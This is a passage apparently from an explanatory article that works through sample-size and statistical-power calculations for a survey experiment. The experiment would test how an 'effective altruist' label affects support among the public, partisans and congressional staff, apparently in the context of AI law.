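$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people, or about 6,280 for all four versions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split into two groups, could reliably detect only a difference of about 9 points, so a small study that found no effect would prove little. Finding out whether the label's effect differs by 5 points between Republicans and Democrats would take about four times as many people as measuring its overall effect.

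The second version would be the hardest to interpret. If only 1 to 2 per cent of readers know what an effective altruist is, the label could have no effect because the rest don't understand it. Testing it only on people who already know the movement would require 3,140 of them for two groups. If they make up 1.5 per cent of the population, researchers would have to screen about 210,000 Americans to find them. These awareness estimates date from 2025, and the attacks may since have introduced many more people to the term, so researchers would need to repeat the knowledge test first.

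Legislators' staff are more likely to know the term and have more influence over AI law. But with 100 of them in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points. If the label reduced staff support for a bill by 10 points, the experiment would probably miss the effect, even though a drop of that size would matter a great deal in Congress.
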